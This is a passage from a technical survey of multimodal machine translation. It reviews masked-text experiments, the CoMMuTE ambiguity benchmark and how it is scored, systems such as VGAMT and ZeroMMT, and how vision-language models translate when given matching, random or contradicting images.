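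On intact captions, the four systems score within a point of each other, and the multimodal system that benefits least from its images scores highest. When colour words are masked, the best system gets about twice as many right as the text-only one. The quality of the image features and access to separate patches both matter, but neither effect is visible in BLEU scores on intact captions. Li, Lv and colleagues also tried features from a network trained to write image captions. These gave the highest score of all on intact captions (42.50) but were weaker than ViT features when four nouns were masked (25.50).

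The ResNet row is hard to reconcile with the earlier masked-text run by Wu and colleagues, in which Gated Fusion with ResNet features gained 3.4 BLEU points. The heavier masking in that run may explain the difference. Either way, a design can pass one masking test and nearly fail another, and a failure may be due more to the image features than to how the network combines them with the text.

Sentences with several masked words remain difficult even for systems built for the purpose. The system in *Efficient Object-Level Visual Context Modeling for Multimodal Machine Translation* (Wang and Xiong, 2021) had trouble with short sentences in which several masked words belonged to the same category, where it had to work out which word matched which object in the picture.

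### How many gaps the text can fill

The text-only colour scores show that a system can fill a gap correctly without looking at the picture. In *Distilling Translations with Visual Awareness*, Ive, Madhyastha and Specia (2019) counted by hand how many gaps three English-to-German systems each filled correctly, using 50 sentences for each kind of masking. The first was an ordinary text-only system. The second, also text-only, wrote a draft and then revised it. The third revised its draft using a list of objects that a detector had found in the picture.

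Of 84 masked words for people, the ordinary system got 43 right, the text-only reviser 46 and the reviser with objects 51. So text alone was enough for most of the gaps that any system filled. The systems tended to associate men with sport and women with cooking, and in this dataset those associations were usually right. The picture helped where the sentence gave no such hint. In a French example, "The ___ is outside enjoying a summer day", one text-only system guessed a man and the other a woman, while the reviser with objects wrote *enfant* ("child") for a boy.

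Ive and colleagues also masked words that have several translations in the training data. Of 88 such gaps, the three systems filled 29, 25 and 33. The gains are small for samples of this size, and adding detected objects made some translations worse. When "field" was masked in a sentence about farmers harvesting rice, the text-only system correctly wrote *Reisfeld* ("rice field"), while the system with objects wrote *Reishut* ("rice hat"), apparently because the detector had reported clothing.

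### Ambiguous sentences without gaps

Li, Ataman and Sennrich removed gender information from the source text without leaving gaps in the sentences. To build AmbigCaps, the Turkish–English dataset described earlier, they started with Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million captioned images in which general words such as "person" or "actor" had already replaced names. They discarded captions containing nouns that reveal gender, such as "king" or "lady", and professions that occurred with only one gender in the data, such as "football player", which always came with a male pronoun. They then used Google Translate to translate the remaining captions into Turkish, where *o* means both "he" and "she".

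The Turkish sentences are complete, and no placeholder marks the missing gender. Gated Fusion still learned to take the gender from the picture, as described in the previous section. The overall score hardly reflects this, at about one BLEU point above text alone (36.68 against 35.71). Gated Fusion's accuracy on gender provides stronger evidence than the masking experiments do that a simple multimodal network can resolve an ambiguity in an ordinary-looking sentence.

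It is also narrow, because a system needs only one bit of information from the picture to choose between "he" and "she". Anything that correlates with gender in photographs, such as hair or clothes, can supply it, so the system doesn't have to work out which person the pronoun refers to. The scoring doesn't test whether it can, because gender accuracy leaves out sentences that contain both male and female pronouns. A system that had learned only "if there is a woman in the picture, write *she*" could do well on the rest.

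Futeral, Schmid and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Multimodal Machine Translation*, add that such datasets are prone to uneven distributions that let text-only systems do well. AmbigCaps seems to have this problem, since the text-only system got 73.9% of the genders right. They also point out that the method doesn't extend to other ambiguities. Translating "he" into Turkish removes the gender without requiring a choice, but translating "mole" into French requires choosing the right meaning first.

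Li, Ataman and Sennrich also tried a more general remedy, replacing random source words with a placeholder. On the Turkish version of Multi30K, the number of Gated Fusion translations that changed when the system was given a random picture rose from 20 to 192. But the BLEU score was no lower with random pictures than with matching ones, so although the system had become more sensitive to the picture, there was no sign that it used the picture more correctly. Their other design, which places image regions next to the words, did become more dependent on the right picture. A random picture lowered its score by 0.90 BLEU points, compared with 0.25 without the placeholders.

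### Wrong words in place of missing ones

Real captions contain mistakes more often than gaps. In *Understanding the Effect of Textual Adversaries in Multimodal Machine Translation*, Dutta Chowdhury and Elliott (2019) changed words in the captions of the 2017 German test set but kept the correct images. They tested decinit, trgmul and hierattn, the three systems from Elliott's image-swapping experiments, all trained on intact captions. The table shows how many Meteor points each system lost. The original caption in the example is "Two people walking on the beach."

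| Change | Example | Text-only | decinit | trgmul | hierattn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | Four people walking on the beach | 14.6 | 14.0 | 14.8 | 13.2 |
| Noun | Two people walking on the grass | 10.4 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Noun phrases switched | The beach walking on two people | 10.5 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Preposition | Two people walking through the beach | 6.3 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

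The multimodal systems lost about as much as the text-only one, so the pictures did little or nothing to help them correct the captions. Given "A city paddles an inflatable canoe" and a photograph of a man in a canoe, hierattn translated the subject as *eine Stadt* (a city). Random pictures lowered hierattn's score by only 2.0 points and did not lower the scores of the other two.

These figures support the view that systems trained on intact captions rely mostly on the text, but they don't clearly show that the systems failed. Dutta Chowdhury and Elliott scored the outputs against translations of the original captions, so a system that faithfully translated the "four" in an altered caption as *vier* lost points. It is debatable whether the system should have trusted the picture instead, since a human translator might well keep the "four" and query it. Some altered sentences were also ungrammatical,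 and part of the large loss for numbers probably came from words such as "seventeen" that the systems had never learned.

In an example from Caglayan and colleagues, an English caption had "song" where the writer meant "son". The multimodal system trained on intact captions translated the error as *chanson*. The system trained on masked captions received a placeholder instead of the word, attended to the right part of the photograph and produced *enfant* ("child"). The systems differed in both input and training, though, since the placeholder marked a missing word and the second system had been trained on captions with such gaps.

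### A gap is not an ambiguous word

Both differences make results on masked text weaker evidence about natural ambiguity. In "He is holding a bat", nothing marks "bat" as the word to check. A system has to recognise that the word has two possible translations and that the rest of the sentence doesn't decide between them. A placeholder removes that step by marking where information is missing. Li, Lv and colleagues even used different placeholders for colours, people, singular nouns and plural nouns, which also indicated what kind of thing to look for in the picture. A system could learn to name what is in the picture whenever a placeholder appears, but still ignore the picture when the sentence is intact.

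A masked noun could be almost anything, so recovering it is harder than choosing between two senses of "bat". But masking also leaves no word for the system to misread. With an ambiguous word, the system may already strongly favor the more common sense, and the picture has to override that bias.

Peng, Zeng and Zhao (2022), in *Distill the Image to Nowhere*, object to the task itself. They argue that faithfulness comes first in translation, so if a sentence is missing a keyword, its translation should be missing it too. On this view, a system that adds "blue" from the photograph is describing the picture rather than translating the sentence. The objection is partly right for colours and nouns, where the picture supplies something the sentence no longer contains. It doesn't apply to "bat", because a translator into French or Chinese has to pick one meaning and the picture shows which is faithful.

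Futeral and colleagues think that tests with masked inputs reveal little about how well a system disambiguates complete sentences. They tested Gated Fusion on CoMMuTE, and it did no better than guessing, scoring 50.0% in French, 49.7% in German and 51.0% in Czech. A design that can recover masked words from pictures may therefore be useless for natural ambiguities. But this Gated Fusion model was trained on intact Multi30K captions, so the result leaves open whether training on masked captions would have helped.

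In a more direct test, Mąka and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL 4B, Qwen3-VL 8B and IDEFICS 9B on Multi30K with random words dropped from the source, then tested them on the complete sentences of CoMMuTE. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, dropping words raised accuracy by 1.1 to 6.7 percentage points for all three models in German, French and Czech. The average gain was 3.6 points. Masking only colours, people and other nouns raised accuracy by 1.6 points on average, and lowered it in one of the nine combinations of model and language. Futeral and colleagues had already included masking in the training of their own translation system.

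So some of what a model learns from text with missing words carries over to ambiguous words. The gains are modest, and these models could already use pictures, since they scored between 64% and 75% before any of this training. In German, ordinary training on Multi30K lowers accuracy, and much of the benefit of dropping words came from preventing that loss.

The original reasoning was that a picture matters when the text leaves something open. Wang and colleagues' BLEU scores for Qwen3.5-9B showed that this also holds for complete sentences. For example, they had labelled the sentence "The dummies need to be cleaned" as "vision needed". The model translated "dummies" into Chinese as mannequins without the picture and as babies' dummies with it.

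## Ambiguous sentences paired with two images

Complete but ambiguous sentences, such as "The dummies need to be cleaned", are rare in ordinary captions, so a test of natural ambiguity has to collect them deliberately. The first attempts searched existing captions for ambiguous words, but mostly found sentences that a translator can translate correctly without the picture.

### Ambiguous words in clear sentences

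*Multimodal Lexical Translation* (Lala and Specia, 2018) introduced the task of translating a single ambiguous word rather than a whole caption. Each item in its dataset consists of an ambiguous English word, the sentence it comes from, an image, and the translation of the word that fits both the sentence and the image. Futeral and colleagues later found that the sentence was generally enough to resolve the ambiguity in this dataset.

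*Grounded Word Sense Translation*, a follow-up by Lala, Madhyastha and Specia, examines words from Multi30K that have several translations with different meanings, 745 for German and 661 for French. Annotators who picked the right translations needed the picture for only 7.8% of the German samples and 8.6% of the French ones. A system could also do well without even the sentence, because each word's most frequent translation was right in 65% of the German samples and 77% of the French ones.

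3AM (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a set of about 26,000 English captions with Chinese translations, has the same weakness. Its makers used software to choose captions containing words with several senses, including "A lot of rolls of toilet paper." In *VIDA*, Pan, Wang and Biemann (2026) searched a pool drawn mostly from 3AM for captions that do need their image. After they removed pairs whose picture didn't match the text, 14,993 were left. Two language models, given only the text, both labelled 2,500 of these as ambiguous. Their labels rarely differed, so both must have labelled roughly 12,000 captions as clear without the picture.

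Sentences that contain an ambiguous word may even be less likely to need a picture. Wang and colleagues tried a rule that loads the picture whenever a sentence contains a word from a list of ambiguous words. The rule loaded it for 69.2% of the sentences that are clear from the text alone, but for only 48.1% of the sentences that need the picture. Sentence length may explain this, since a longer sentence is more likely both to contain a listed word and to make its meaning clear.

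### How CoMMuTE works

CoMMuTE contains 155 short English sentences, each containing a different ambiguous word. Futeral and colleagues took 29 of them from an earlier test of translation in context and wrote the rest. They paired each sentence with two photographs, one for each meaning, and native speakers translated both meanings into French, German and Czech. The sentences don't have to describe the photographs. For example, "We'll have to get rid of that mole" is something a person could say about either photograph in its pair, rather than a caption.

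The system being tested doesn't write anything. It receives the English sentence, one picture and a finished translation, and it computes how probable that translation is. The measure is perplexity:

perplexity(y) = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(yₖ | x, v, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

Here x is the English sentence, v is the picture, and y₁ to y_N are the pieces of the translation. Perplexity is 1 if the system gives every piece a probability of 1, and 2 if, for example, it gives every piece a probability of 1/2. Dividing by N keeps a translation from scoring worse just because it is longer.

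The system is correct if the translation that fits the picture has a perplexity no higher than that of the other translation. Each sentence gives two comparisons, one per picture, and the score is the share of the 310 comparisons that the system gets right. Futeral and colleagues' own system got both right for "There are some chips in a bowl". With a photograph of French fries, it gave the translation with *frites* (fries) a perplexity of 1.19 and the one with *jetons* (poker chips) 1.73. With a photograph of poker chips, it gave the *jetons* translation 1.13 and the *frites* translation 1.55.

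### What a score means

A system that does not use the images scores exactly 50%. For such a system, p(y|x,v) is the same with either picture, and so is the perplexity of each translation. The same translation therefore has the lower perplexity both times, which is right for one picture and wrong for the other. This holds however well the system translates and however much more common one of the meanings is. In Lala and colleagues' data, by contrast, always guessing the common meaning would score 65% or 77%.

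The one exception is an exact tie, which the rule counts as correct for both pictures. *Assessing the Role of Imagery in Multimodal Machine Translation* (Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter rule that counts a tie as wrong, but two different translations will hardly ever have exactly the same perplexity.

The converse does not hold, since a system can score 50% without being blind. Four things can happen with each sentence:

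| Preferred with picture 1 | Preferred with picture 2 | Comparisons correct | Share of sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation 1 | Translation 2 | 2 of 2 | a |
| Translation 1 | Translation 1 | 1 of 2 | part of b |
| Translation 2 | Translation 2 | 1 of 2 | part of b |
| Translation 2 | Translation 1 | 0 of 2 | c |

The shares add up to 1, so b = 1 − a − c. The accuracy A is therefore

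A = a + b/2 = (1 + a − c)/2

and rearranging gives

a − c = 2A − 1

If a is the share of sentences the system translates correctly under both pictures, and c is the share it gets wrong under both, then a + c measures how often the picture changes the preferred translation, while a measures how often the system uses the pictures correctly. If the preference switched at random, a and c would be about equal and the score would be close to 50%. An accuracy of 67.1% means that a − c is 34.2%. Since c can't be negative, a is at least 34.2%, or 53 of the 155 sentences. It could be as high as 67.1%, but only if the system were wrong under both pictures for all the other sentences.

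### A system that scores above chance

Futeral and colleagues tested three earlier multimodal designs along with their own, VGAMT. Graph-MMT links words to image regions, and VTLM + MMT first learns to fill gaps in captions with the help of pictures. The table gives the average accuracy over three training runs:

| System | French | German | Czech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any text-only system | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
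| Graph-MMT | 50.2% | 49.1% | 49.2% |
| Gated Fusion | 50.0% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| VTLM + MMT | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| VGAMT | 67.1% | 59.0% | 55.6% |
| Smallest share of sentences that VGAMT gets right under both pictures | 34.2% | 18.0% | 11.2% |

Scores such as 49.1% and 51.0% show that the pictures occasionally changed the earlier systems' rankings, but made them worse about as often as better. VGAMT's lead is too large to be explained by the choice of sentences. By a rough calculation, a different sample of 155 sentences could move its French score by about four points either way and its Czech score by two or three.

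The gap between the languages is harder to interpret. Futeral and colleagues trained the French system with a learning rate ten times higher than that of the others, which may partly explain the gap. When they later trained a simplified VGAMT on all three languages together, it scored 61.3% in French, 57.1% in German and 57.5% in Czech.

Scores on ordinary captions would not show any of this. On the 2016 French test set, VGAMT and its text-only counterpart both scored 67.2 BLEU. In German, VGAMT scored slightly lower, at 43.3 against 43.6.

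### How VGAMT learns to use the picture

VGAMT is built on mBART, a text-only translation model. Futeral and colleagues first trained mBART further on millions of sentence pairs (25.6 million for French). They then froze its weights and added small trainable layers called adapters, so the system could learn to use images without losing its ability to translate.

It receives each picture in two forms. CLIP, a network that learned from images and their captions, supplies one vector for the whole scene. MDETR, an object detector, supplies vectors for separate regions and links each region to words in the sentence. The encoder uses these links to limit which parts of the input can influence each other. If s_ij is the usual attention score between positions i and j, the weight becomes

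weight(i,j) = c_ij exp(s_ij) / Σₗ c_il exp(s_il)

where c_ij is 1 for two words, for two regions, and for a word and a region that MDETR has linked, and 0 for any other pair. A word can therefore draw on its own region but not on unrelated ones. All words can draw on the CLIP vector.

The system trains equally on two tasks. One is translating Multi30K captions, which rarely requires the accompanying pictures. The other is predicting masked words with the help of the picture, using about two million English captions from Conceptual Captions with 25% of the words masked.

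Futeral and colleagues then removed or changed one part at a time and retrained the French system:

| Version | Accuracy on CoMMuTE | BLEU, 2016 captions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full VGAMT | 67.1% | 67.2 |
| No masked-word task | 52.0% | 67.7 |
| No CLIP vector | 50.3% | 66.4 |
| No MDETR regions | 63.0% | 66.7 |
| No limits on which words and regions can interact | 64.6% | 67.0 |
| Masked-word task first, translation afterwards | 63.3% | 66.2 |
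| All weights trainable, no adapters | 60.5% | 66.9 |

Without the masked-word task, the system nearly stops using pictures, but its score on captions rises slightly, so a developer choosing by BLEU would have picked the version that barely uses the images. This result also strengthens the evidence from masked text, since learning to fill gaps in English captions helped the system translate complete, ambiguous sentences. The gain is 15 points, far more than the few points that Mąka and colleagues gained by dropping words from Multi30K. Part of the difference probably comes from the extra two million pictures, which VGAMT used only in the masked-word task.

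The CLIP vector matters more than the separate regions. When Futeral and colleagues examined how the system processed "The fans were still out of order", they found that the word "fans" drew more on the CLIP vector than on the region linked to it. A general impression of the scene is often enough to tell a stadium crowd from a cooling device, so a high score on CoMMuTE doesn't show that a system has found the relevant object.

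### Comparing pictures instead of translations

Even when VGAMT ranks the wrong translation first, the picture can shift its probabilities in the right direction. For "The beam seems to be moving" and a picture of a ray of light, it gave the correct *rayon* a perplexity of 1.85 and the incorrect *poutre* (a wooden beam) 1.41. This counts as a mistake, since lower perplexity means the model finds a translation more likely. But *rayon* was less likely still with a picture of a wooden beam, where its perplexity rose to 2.62.

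Kashani Motlagh and colleagues designed a measure that captures such cases. They keep the translation fixed and compare its perplexity when the system is given each of the two pictures. The system is correct if the matching picture gives the lower value. They also report how often a system gets both comparisons for a sentence right, much as in Winoground, a test with two captions and two images. For the original ranking of translations, this is the share a.

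They tested French systems, including a simpler VGAMT that uses only the CLIP vector. The column for c follows from their other figures:

| System | Ranking translations: accuracy | Right under both pictures (a) | Wrong under both (c) | Ranking pictures: accuracy | Right for both translations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGAMT, CLIP only | 63% | 26% | about 0% | 81% | 66% |
| Gated Fusion | 50% | 2% | about 2% | 51% | 11% |
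| Gated Fusion, gate fixed at 0.5 | 50% | 7% | about 7% | 50% | 13% |

Nearly every change in this VGAMT's preference was an improvement. The lower limit of 2A − 1 is therefore close to the true share, and if the full system behaves the same way, pictures determine its preference for about a third of the French sentences, not two thirds. Gated Fusion with its gate held open scores 50% even though the pictures changed its preference in about one sentence in seven, because half of those changes were wrong.

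VGAMT does better in the last two columns. In 66% of the sentences, each translation became more probable with its own picture than with the other one, but the effect was strong enough to make the system choose correctly both times in only 26%. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues conclude that the system interprets the pictures reasonably well but that its text-based preference for one translation is too strong. Comparing two pictures for the same translation cancels out that preference. They also tried rescaling the probabilities and leaving out the opening words that two translations share, but neither raised the accuracy of the original ranking.

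Another of their experiments is less convincing. They collected four more pictures for each meaning and chose, for every sentence, the pair that suited the system best. VGAMT then got both picture comparisons right for 92% of the sentences, which they take as evidence that it internally understands the imagery. But the same selection raised Gated Fusion with its gate fixed at 0.5, which had been at chance, from 13% to 76%. With 25 possible pairs per sentence, at least one will usually favour a system by luck. The experiment does show that results depend heavily on the choice of photographs, since VGAMT fell to 33% with the least favourable pairs.

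### ZeroMMT and the price of following the picture

VGAMT needs human-translated captions, which are expensive. The German part of Multi30K cost €23,000. In 2024, Futeral and colleagues introduced ZeroMMT, a zero-shot translation method that needs only English captions with pictures. They also had professional translators extend CoMMuTE to Arabic, Russian and Chinese.

ZeroMMT adds adapters and an image vector to NLLB, a frozen multilingual translation model, and uses NLLB's own translations of 2.8 million captions as training material. Training combines two goals:

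loss = masked-word loss + λ × KL penalty

The masked-word loss is computed on captions with a quarter of their words missing, as in VGAMT. The KL penalty helps preserve the system's ability to translate by penalizing differences between its probabilities for a complete caption and those of the original NLLB. The two goals conflict because NLLB translates without the picture. Futeral and colleagues set λ to 0.1. In the smallest version, with 600 million weights, removing the masked-word loss lowered average accuracy on CoMMuTE from 56.9% to 50.3%. Removing the penalty raised accuracy to 58.9%, but average BLEU on ordinary test sets fell from 32.7 to 14.1.

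| System | French | German | Czech | Arabic | Russian | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZeroMMT, 600 million weights | 58.7% | 55.7% | 55.5% | 56.1% | 57.2% | 58.2% |
| ZeroMMT, 3.3 billion weights | 65.0% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 58.9% | 62.9% | 60.1% |
| Multilingual OpenFlamingo | 68.5% | 63.7% | 59.1% | 61.3% | 67.4% | 66.5% |
| Matching with NLLB-SigLIP | 75.0% | 83.7% | 76.0% | 82.6% | 75.8% | 88.1% |

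The largest ZeroMMT is within half a BLEU point of its text-only counterpart in French, German and Czech, and about one point behind in Chinese. Multilingual OpenFlamingo, a general vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, mostly ranks the translations better but translates much worse, scoring only 3.3 BLEU in Czech.

NLLB-SigLIP measures how well a translation matches each of the two pictures, but doesn't translate. Futeral and colleagues treat its score as an approximate upper limit for systems with the same kind of image features. However, it compares pictures for a fixed translation, the easier comparison, in which any preference for one translation based on the text alone cancels out. Some of the gap between its score and ZeroMMT's may therefore reflect the difference between the two tests.

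A further experiment supports the view that the text's preference holds these systems back. Without any retraining, Futeral and colleagues exaggerated the picture's effect on each prediction:

output = text-only prediction + γ × (prediction with picture − text-only prediction)

With γ = 1 this is ordinary ZeroMMT. The largest version gave these averages over all languages:

| γ | Accuracy on CoMMuTE | BLEU on ordinary test sets |
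| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 61.6% | 37.6 |
| 1.5 | 65.8% | 36.8 |
| 2 | 68.5% | 35.0 |
| 3 | 71.7% | 28.8 |

Raising the setting from 1 to 1.5 improves accuracy by 4.2 points and lowers BLEU by less than one point. At 3, the system does worse on sentences that don't need a picture, which are much more common. Any fixed setting is a compromise. Futeral and colleagues suggest that a future system should detect ambiguity first and use the picture only for ambiguous sentences, as Wang and colleagues' router does.

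Describing the picture in text also works. *Scaling Laws for Conditional Emergence of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) describes an experiment in which a VLM wrote a detailed English description of each picture, and text-only NLLB received it after the ambiguous sentence. This beat the previous best German score on CoMMuTE, 63.7%. NLLB could evidently use the information as text, so a good score doesn't require a translation model that processes images itself.

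### What ranking leaves untested

Choosing between two translations is easier in one respect than writing one, because the system is given both meanings and doesn't have to come up with the less common one itself. The ranking is also noisy, because the two translations often differ in more than the ambiguous word. For example, the French sentences for "mole" use different verbs for getting rid of it, and perplexity counts every word equally.

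Free translation is harder to score. When Futeral and colleagues used VGAMT to translate the CoMMuTE sentences into French, it scored 32.2 BLEU, while the text-only system scored 34.5. Yet for one sentence paired with a picture of a bow, VGAMT wrote *noeud*, a correct synonym of the reference *ruban*, and the text-only system wrote *noeud papillon* (bow tie). BLEU doesn't count synonyms as matches, so its scores can be misleading even when every sentence needs its picture.

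Human judges compared the largest version of ZeroMMT with text-only NLLB on 100 items from CoMMuTE, with the pictures in view. In French they preferred ZeroMMT 34 times and NLLB twice, and saw no difference in the other 64. They also preferred ZeroMMT in Arabic, by 24 to 2, and in Chinese, by 23 to 9. The benefit of images therefore extends to translations the model generates freely, although most translations were no better with the picture.

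CoMMuTE is also a poor measure of how well a system translates longer text. In *The case for evaluating multimodal translation models on text datasets*, Vijayan, Bowen and colleagues (2024) recommend combining it with Multi30K and news articles. Gated Fusion, for example, scored 42.0 BLEU on German captions but 1.3 and 0.6 on two sets of news, where a text-only system scored 40.6 and 36.2. It had been trained only on captions, and about 5,280 of the 8,200 different words in the newer news set never occur in its training data. The random pictures paired with the news sentences weren't the problem, since swapping pictures made no difference to Gated Fusion's caption scores.

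CoMMuTE also covers a narrow range of ambiguities. It concentrates on words with two distinct senses, and each picture shows one of them plainly. It doesn't cover ambiguous sentence structure or collective nouns such as "team". VIDA includes 256 collective nouns and 312 sentence-level ambiguities, and requires free translation. Pan and colleagues report that even Qwen3.5-27B, a recent VLM, resolved every marked ambiguity in only 46% of VIDA's test items. *ImgMT* (2026) cites a study by Guerra and Khrapunova in which relevant images helped on CoMMuTE, but not consistently in other fields such as technical documentation.

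CoMMuTE is small and public, so newer models may have been trained on it. The paired design offers some protection, because both translations of each sentence are correct, and memorising them can't raise a system's score above 50%. To score higher from memory, the system would also have to memorise which picture goes with which translation. A large VLM trained on the dataset's pictures and text together could do that, so a high score from such a model is weaker evidence than the same score from VGAMT, which was trained on older data.

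## General vision-language models translating with right, missing and misleading images

CoMMuTE ranks translations by perplexity, which requires the probability that a system assigns to each translation. Companies that sell access to large VLMs generally don't disclose these probabilities, so researchers have to score the translations that the models write. Such tests are more realistic, because users see written translations too, but they are harder to interpret, because a picture can change much more in a free translation than the meaning of one word.

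### Matching, random, contradicting and missing pictures

In *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?*, Senderowicz Guerra and Khrapunova (2026) had six VLMs translate the CoMMuTE sentences into French, German, Arabic, Russian and Chinese. Three were open models with 8 billion parameters (Qwen3-VL-8B, Aya Vision 8B and InternVL3-8B), and three were commercial (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Each model translated the sentences with no picture, with the matching picture, with a random picture from the dataset, and with a contradicting picture that shows the sentence's other meaning.

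They scored the translations with chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference. CoMMuTE has a reference for each meaning, so they could also calculate what they call the disambiguation gap:

gap = chrF(translation, right reference) − chrF(translation, wrong reference)

Words that appear in both references add about the same amount to both scores, so the gap between the scores depends mostly on which meaning the model chose. A model that ignores the pictures has an average gap of zero, for the same reason that it scores exactly 50% on CoMMuTE's translation-ranking task.

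| Picture | Change in chrF compared with no picture, averaged over five languages |
| --- | --- |
| Matching | +2.1 to +5.8 |
| Random | Within 1 point for four models; −2.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −9.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Contradicting | Lower for all six models; −6.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash |

If a model translates better with the matching picture than without one, the reason could be what the picture shows or the mere presence of a picture. Any picture makes the input longer and may lead the model to answer in a different style. A random picture has the same side effects but gives no useful information about the sentence. It made almost no difference for four of the six models, so their gains with matching pictures must come from the content. A contradicting picture should move a model that follows the content towards the wrong meaning, and all six models lost points with contradicting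 pictures.

Testing without a picture separates the benefit of matching pictures from the harm done by random ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the least from matching pictures, but it had the largest difference between matching and random pictures, 11.3 points, mostly because the random pictures made its translations worse. Elliott's swap test compared only those two conditions, so it would make Gemini look like the model that uses pictures most.

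Random pictures probably did not systematically shift Gemini's choice of meaning, as Senderowicz Guerra and Khrapunova infer from its near-zero disambiguation gap with those pictures. The gap is weak evidence for this, because random pictures carry no information about the intended meaning and the average gap should be near zero for any model. The stronger evidence is the nine-point drop in the average score. Switching meanings can't explain that drop alone, because a model that switches loses points against one reference and gains them against the other. The loss must come from the rest of the translation, and part of it may be due to the output format. The prompt asked for the translation in JSON and didn't mention a picture. Where a model didn't follow the format, the researchers scored its whole answer, so any remark about an irrelevant picture would have counted as part of the translation.

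A similar analysis works for the contradicting pictures, because the contradicting picture for one meaning of a sentence is the matching picture for the other. Both conditions therefore use the same sentences and pictures, and only the reference translation changes. The average of the two changes in chrF reflects the effect of having a picture at all, and half the difference between them reflects the effect of which meaning the picture shows. For Gemini, the changes were +2.1 with matching pictures and −6.4 with contradicting ones, which gives a loss of about 2 points from having a picture and a shift of about 4 points towards the meaning shown. By this estimate, Gemini used the pictures about as well as the other models, but its translations got worse in other ways.

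Models thus translate worse with contradicting pictures largely because of the same ability that helps them translate better with matching ones. The loss is still a practical problem for a company that can't be sure its pictures belong to its texts, and Senderowicz Guerra and Khrapunova call reliable matching of images and text a strict requirement. Both work for Welocalize, a translation company, which may explain their focus on deployment.

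Every result comes from a single run. The open models always chose the most probable next piece of text, but the commercial ones sampled at random with their default settings, so their scores could differ somewhat in another run. The authors advise caution about differences of up to 2 points in a single language, and some of the gains are not much larger. The gains also varied by language, which the averages don't show. All three commercial models gained most in French, and Gemini gained almost nothing in other languages. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 gained most in Chinese.

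### Cultural terms

The same study repeated three of the conditions on a different kind of item, in which the English is too general for the target language. The items come from the dataset in *CaMMT* (Villa-Cueva, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2025), which has 5,817 pictures with captions in English and one of 19 other languages. Where a caption contains a culturally specific term, native speakers wrote two English versions. One keeps the term ("This dish is called borsch"), and the other replaces it with a general phrase ("This dish is called a beet soup").

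Senderowicz Guerra and Khrapunova gave the models only the general version to translate into Russian (57 items) or Chinese (44 items). From the photograph, a model could in principle work out that the soup is borsch. But in Russian, the matching picture slightly lowered chrF for every model except GPT-4o. In Chinese, the changes ranged from +2.5 for Qwen3-VL to −2.7 for Gemini. Random pictures lowered scores far more than on CoMMuTE, by up to 17.1 points for Claude in Russian and 27.1 for Gemini in Chinese, while the open models' scores remained largely stable.

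The dataset's own creators reported more positive results. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-VL 32B in 21 regions and in both directions, for a total of 126 comparisons. Native speakers more often preferred the translations made with the picture in 85 comparisons and the text-only ones in 37, with 4 ties. This count ignores the size of each margin, and only one person per region judged the translations. For translations into English, judges who cited the resolution of an ambiguous word as their reason favoured the version made with the picture 432 times and the text-only version 174 times. The most common reason, more natural regional phrasing, was split more evenly, 1,329 to 1,046.

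The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. When Villa-Cueva and colleagues used automatic scores, pictures added 0.7 to 2.5 points for translation into English, but between −0.1 and +0.7 for translation out of English, which is the direction that the later study tested. They also checked how often a model recovered the original cultural term from the general English version:

| Model | Without picture | With picture |
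| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 20.3% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.7% | 44.1% |

The later study was too small to detect an improvement of two to four percentage points, which amounts to one or two items in a set of 44 or 57.

The items are also debatable as a test of ambiguity. "Beet soup" can be correctly translated into Russian word for word, but a translator who does this will score lower because the reference translation uses *borshch*. A model can also often guess the term from the words, as the middle column shows. When the English version already contained the term, pictures made all three models slightly less likely to keep it. For Qwen2.5-VL 32B, the share of terms kept fell from 80.7% to 77.8%.

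The studies' results with random pictures differ, possibly because their prompts did. Villa-Cueva and colleagues found that random pictures consistently lowered scores, including those of open models. They told the models to use the picture as context, an instruction that Senderowicz Guerra and Khrapunova left out.

Results on cultural meaning are better when the picture contains something the sentence leaves out. *Beyond Words Alone* (2026) groups items by where the missing evidence is. Matching pictures raised a judging model's scores by 0.297 on items with visual evidence and by 0.232 on items with mixed evidence. With random pictures, the scores were 0.005 and 0.077 lower than with text alone. Whether a picture helps with a cultural term therefore seems to depend more on the individual item than on the fact that the term is cultural.

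### VIDA and its controls

In VIDA, described earlier, models translate 2,500 ambiguous captions into Chinese. The ambiguity is in a single word in 1,932 of them, and the rest involve collective nouns or sentence-level ambiguity. For example, "got a green thumb" could be read literally, but a picture of a woman gardening shows that it is meant as an idiom.

Pan and colleagues had two native Chinese speakers check whether each reference translation resolved the ambiguity, read fluently and kept the meaning, and rewrite the faulty ones. These checks covered only the translations, so the evidence that an item needs its picture comes mainly from the two language models that selected the captions and from later experiments with missing or random pictures.

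The team trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to judge the translations. It receives the caption, the translation, the ambiguous phrase and its intended meaning, but not the image, and decides whether the translation conveys that meaning. Because it checks for meaning rather than a particular word, it can accept synonyms that a comparison of wording would penalise. On a sample of 500 items, its agreement with human experts was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An item counts as correct only if the translation resolves every marked phrase.

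Taken alone, the 46% that Qwen3.5-27B scored on the 1,148 test items would be easy to misread as the share of ambiguities that the model resolves by looking. Pan and colleagues also ran two controls:

| Model | Matching picture | No picture | Random picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.47% | 38.10% | 36.09% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 44.46% | 36.18% | 34.35% |

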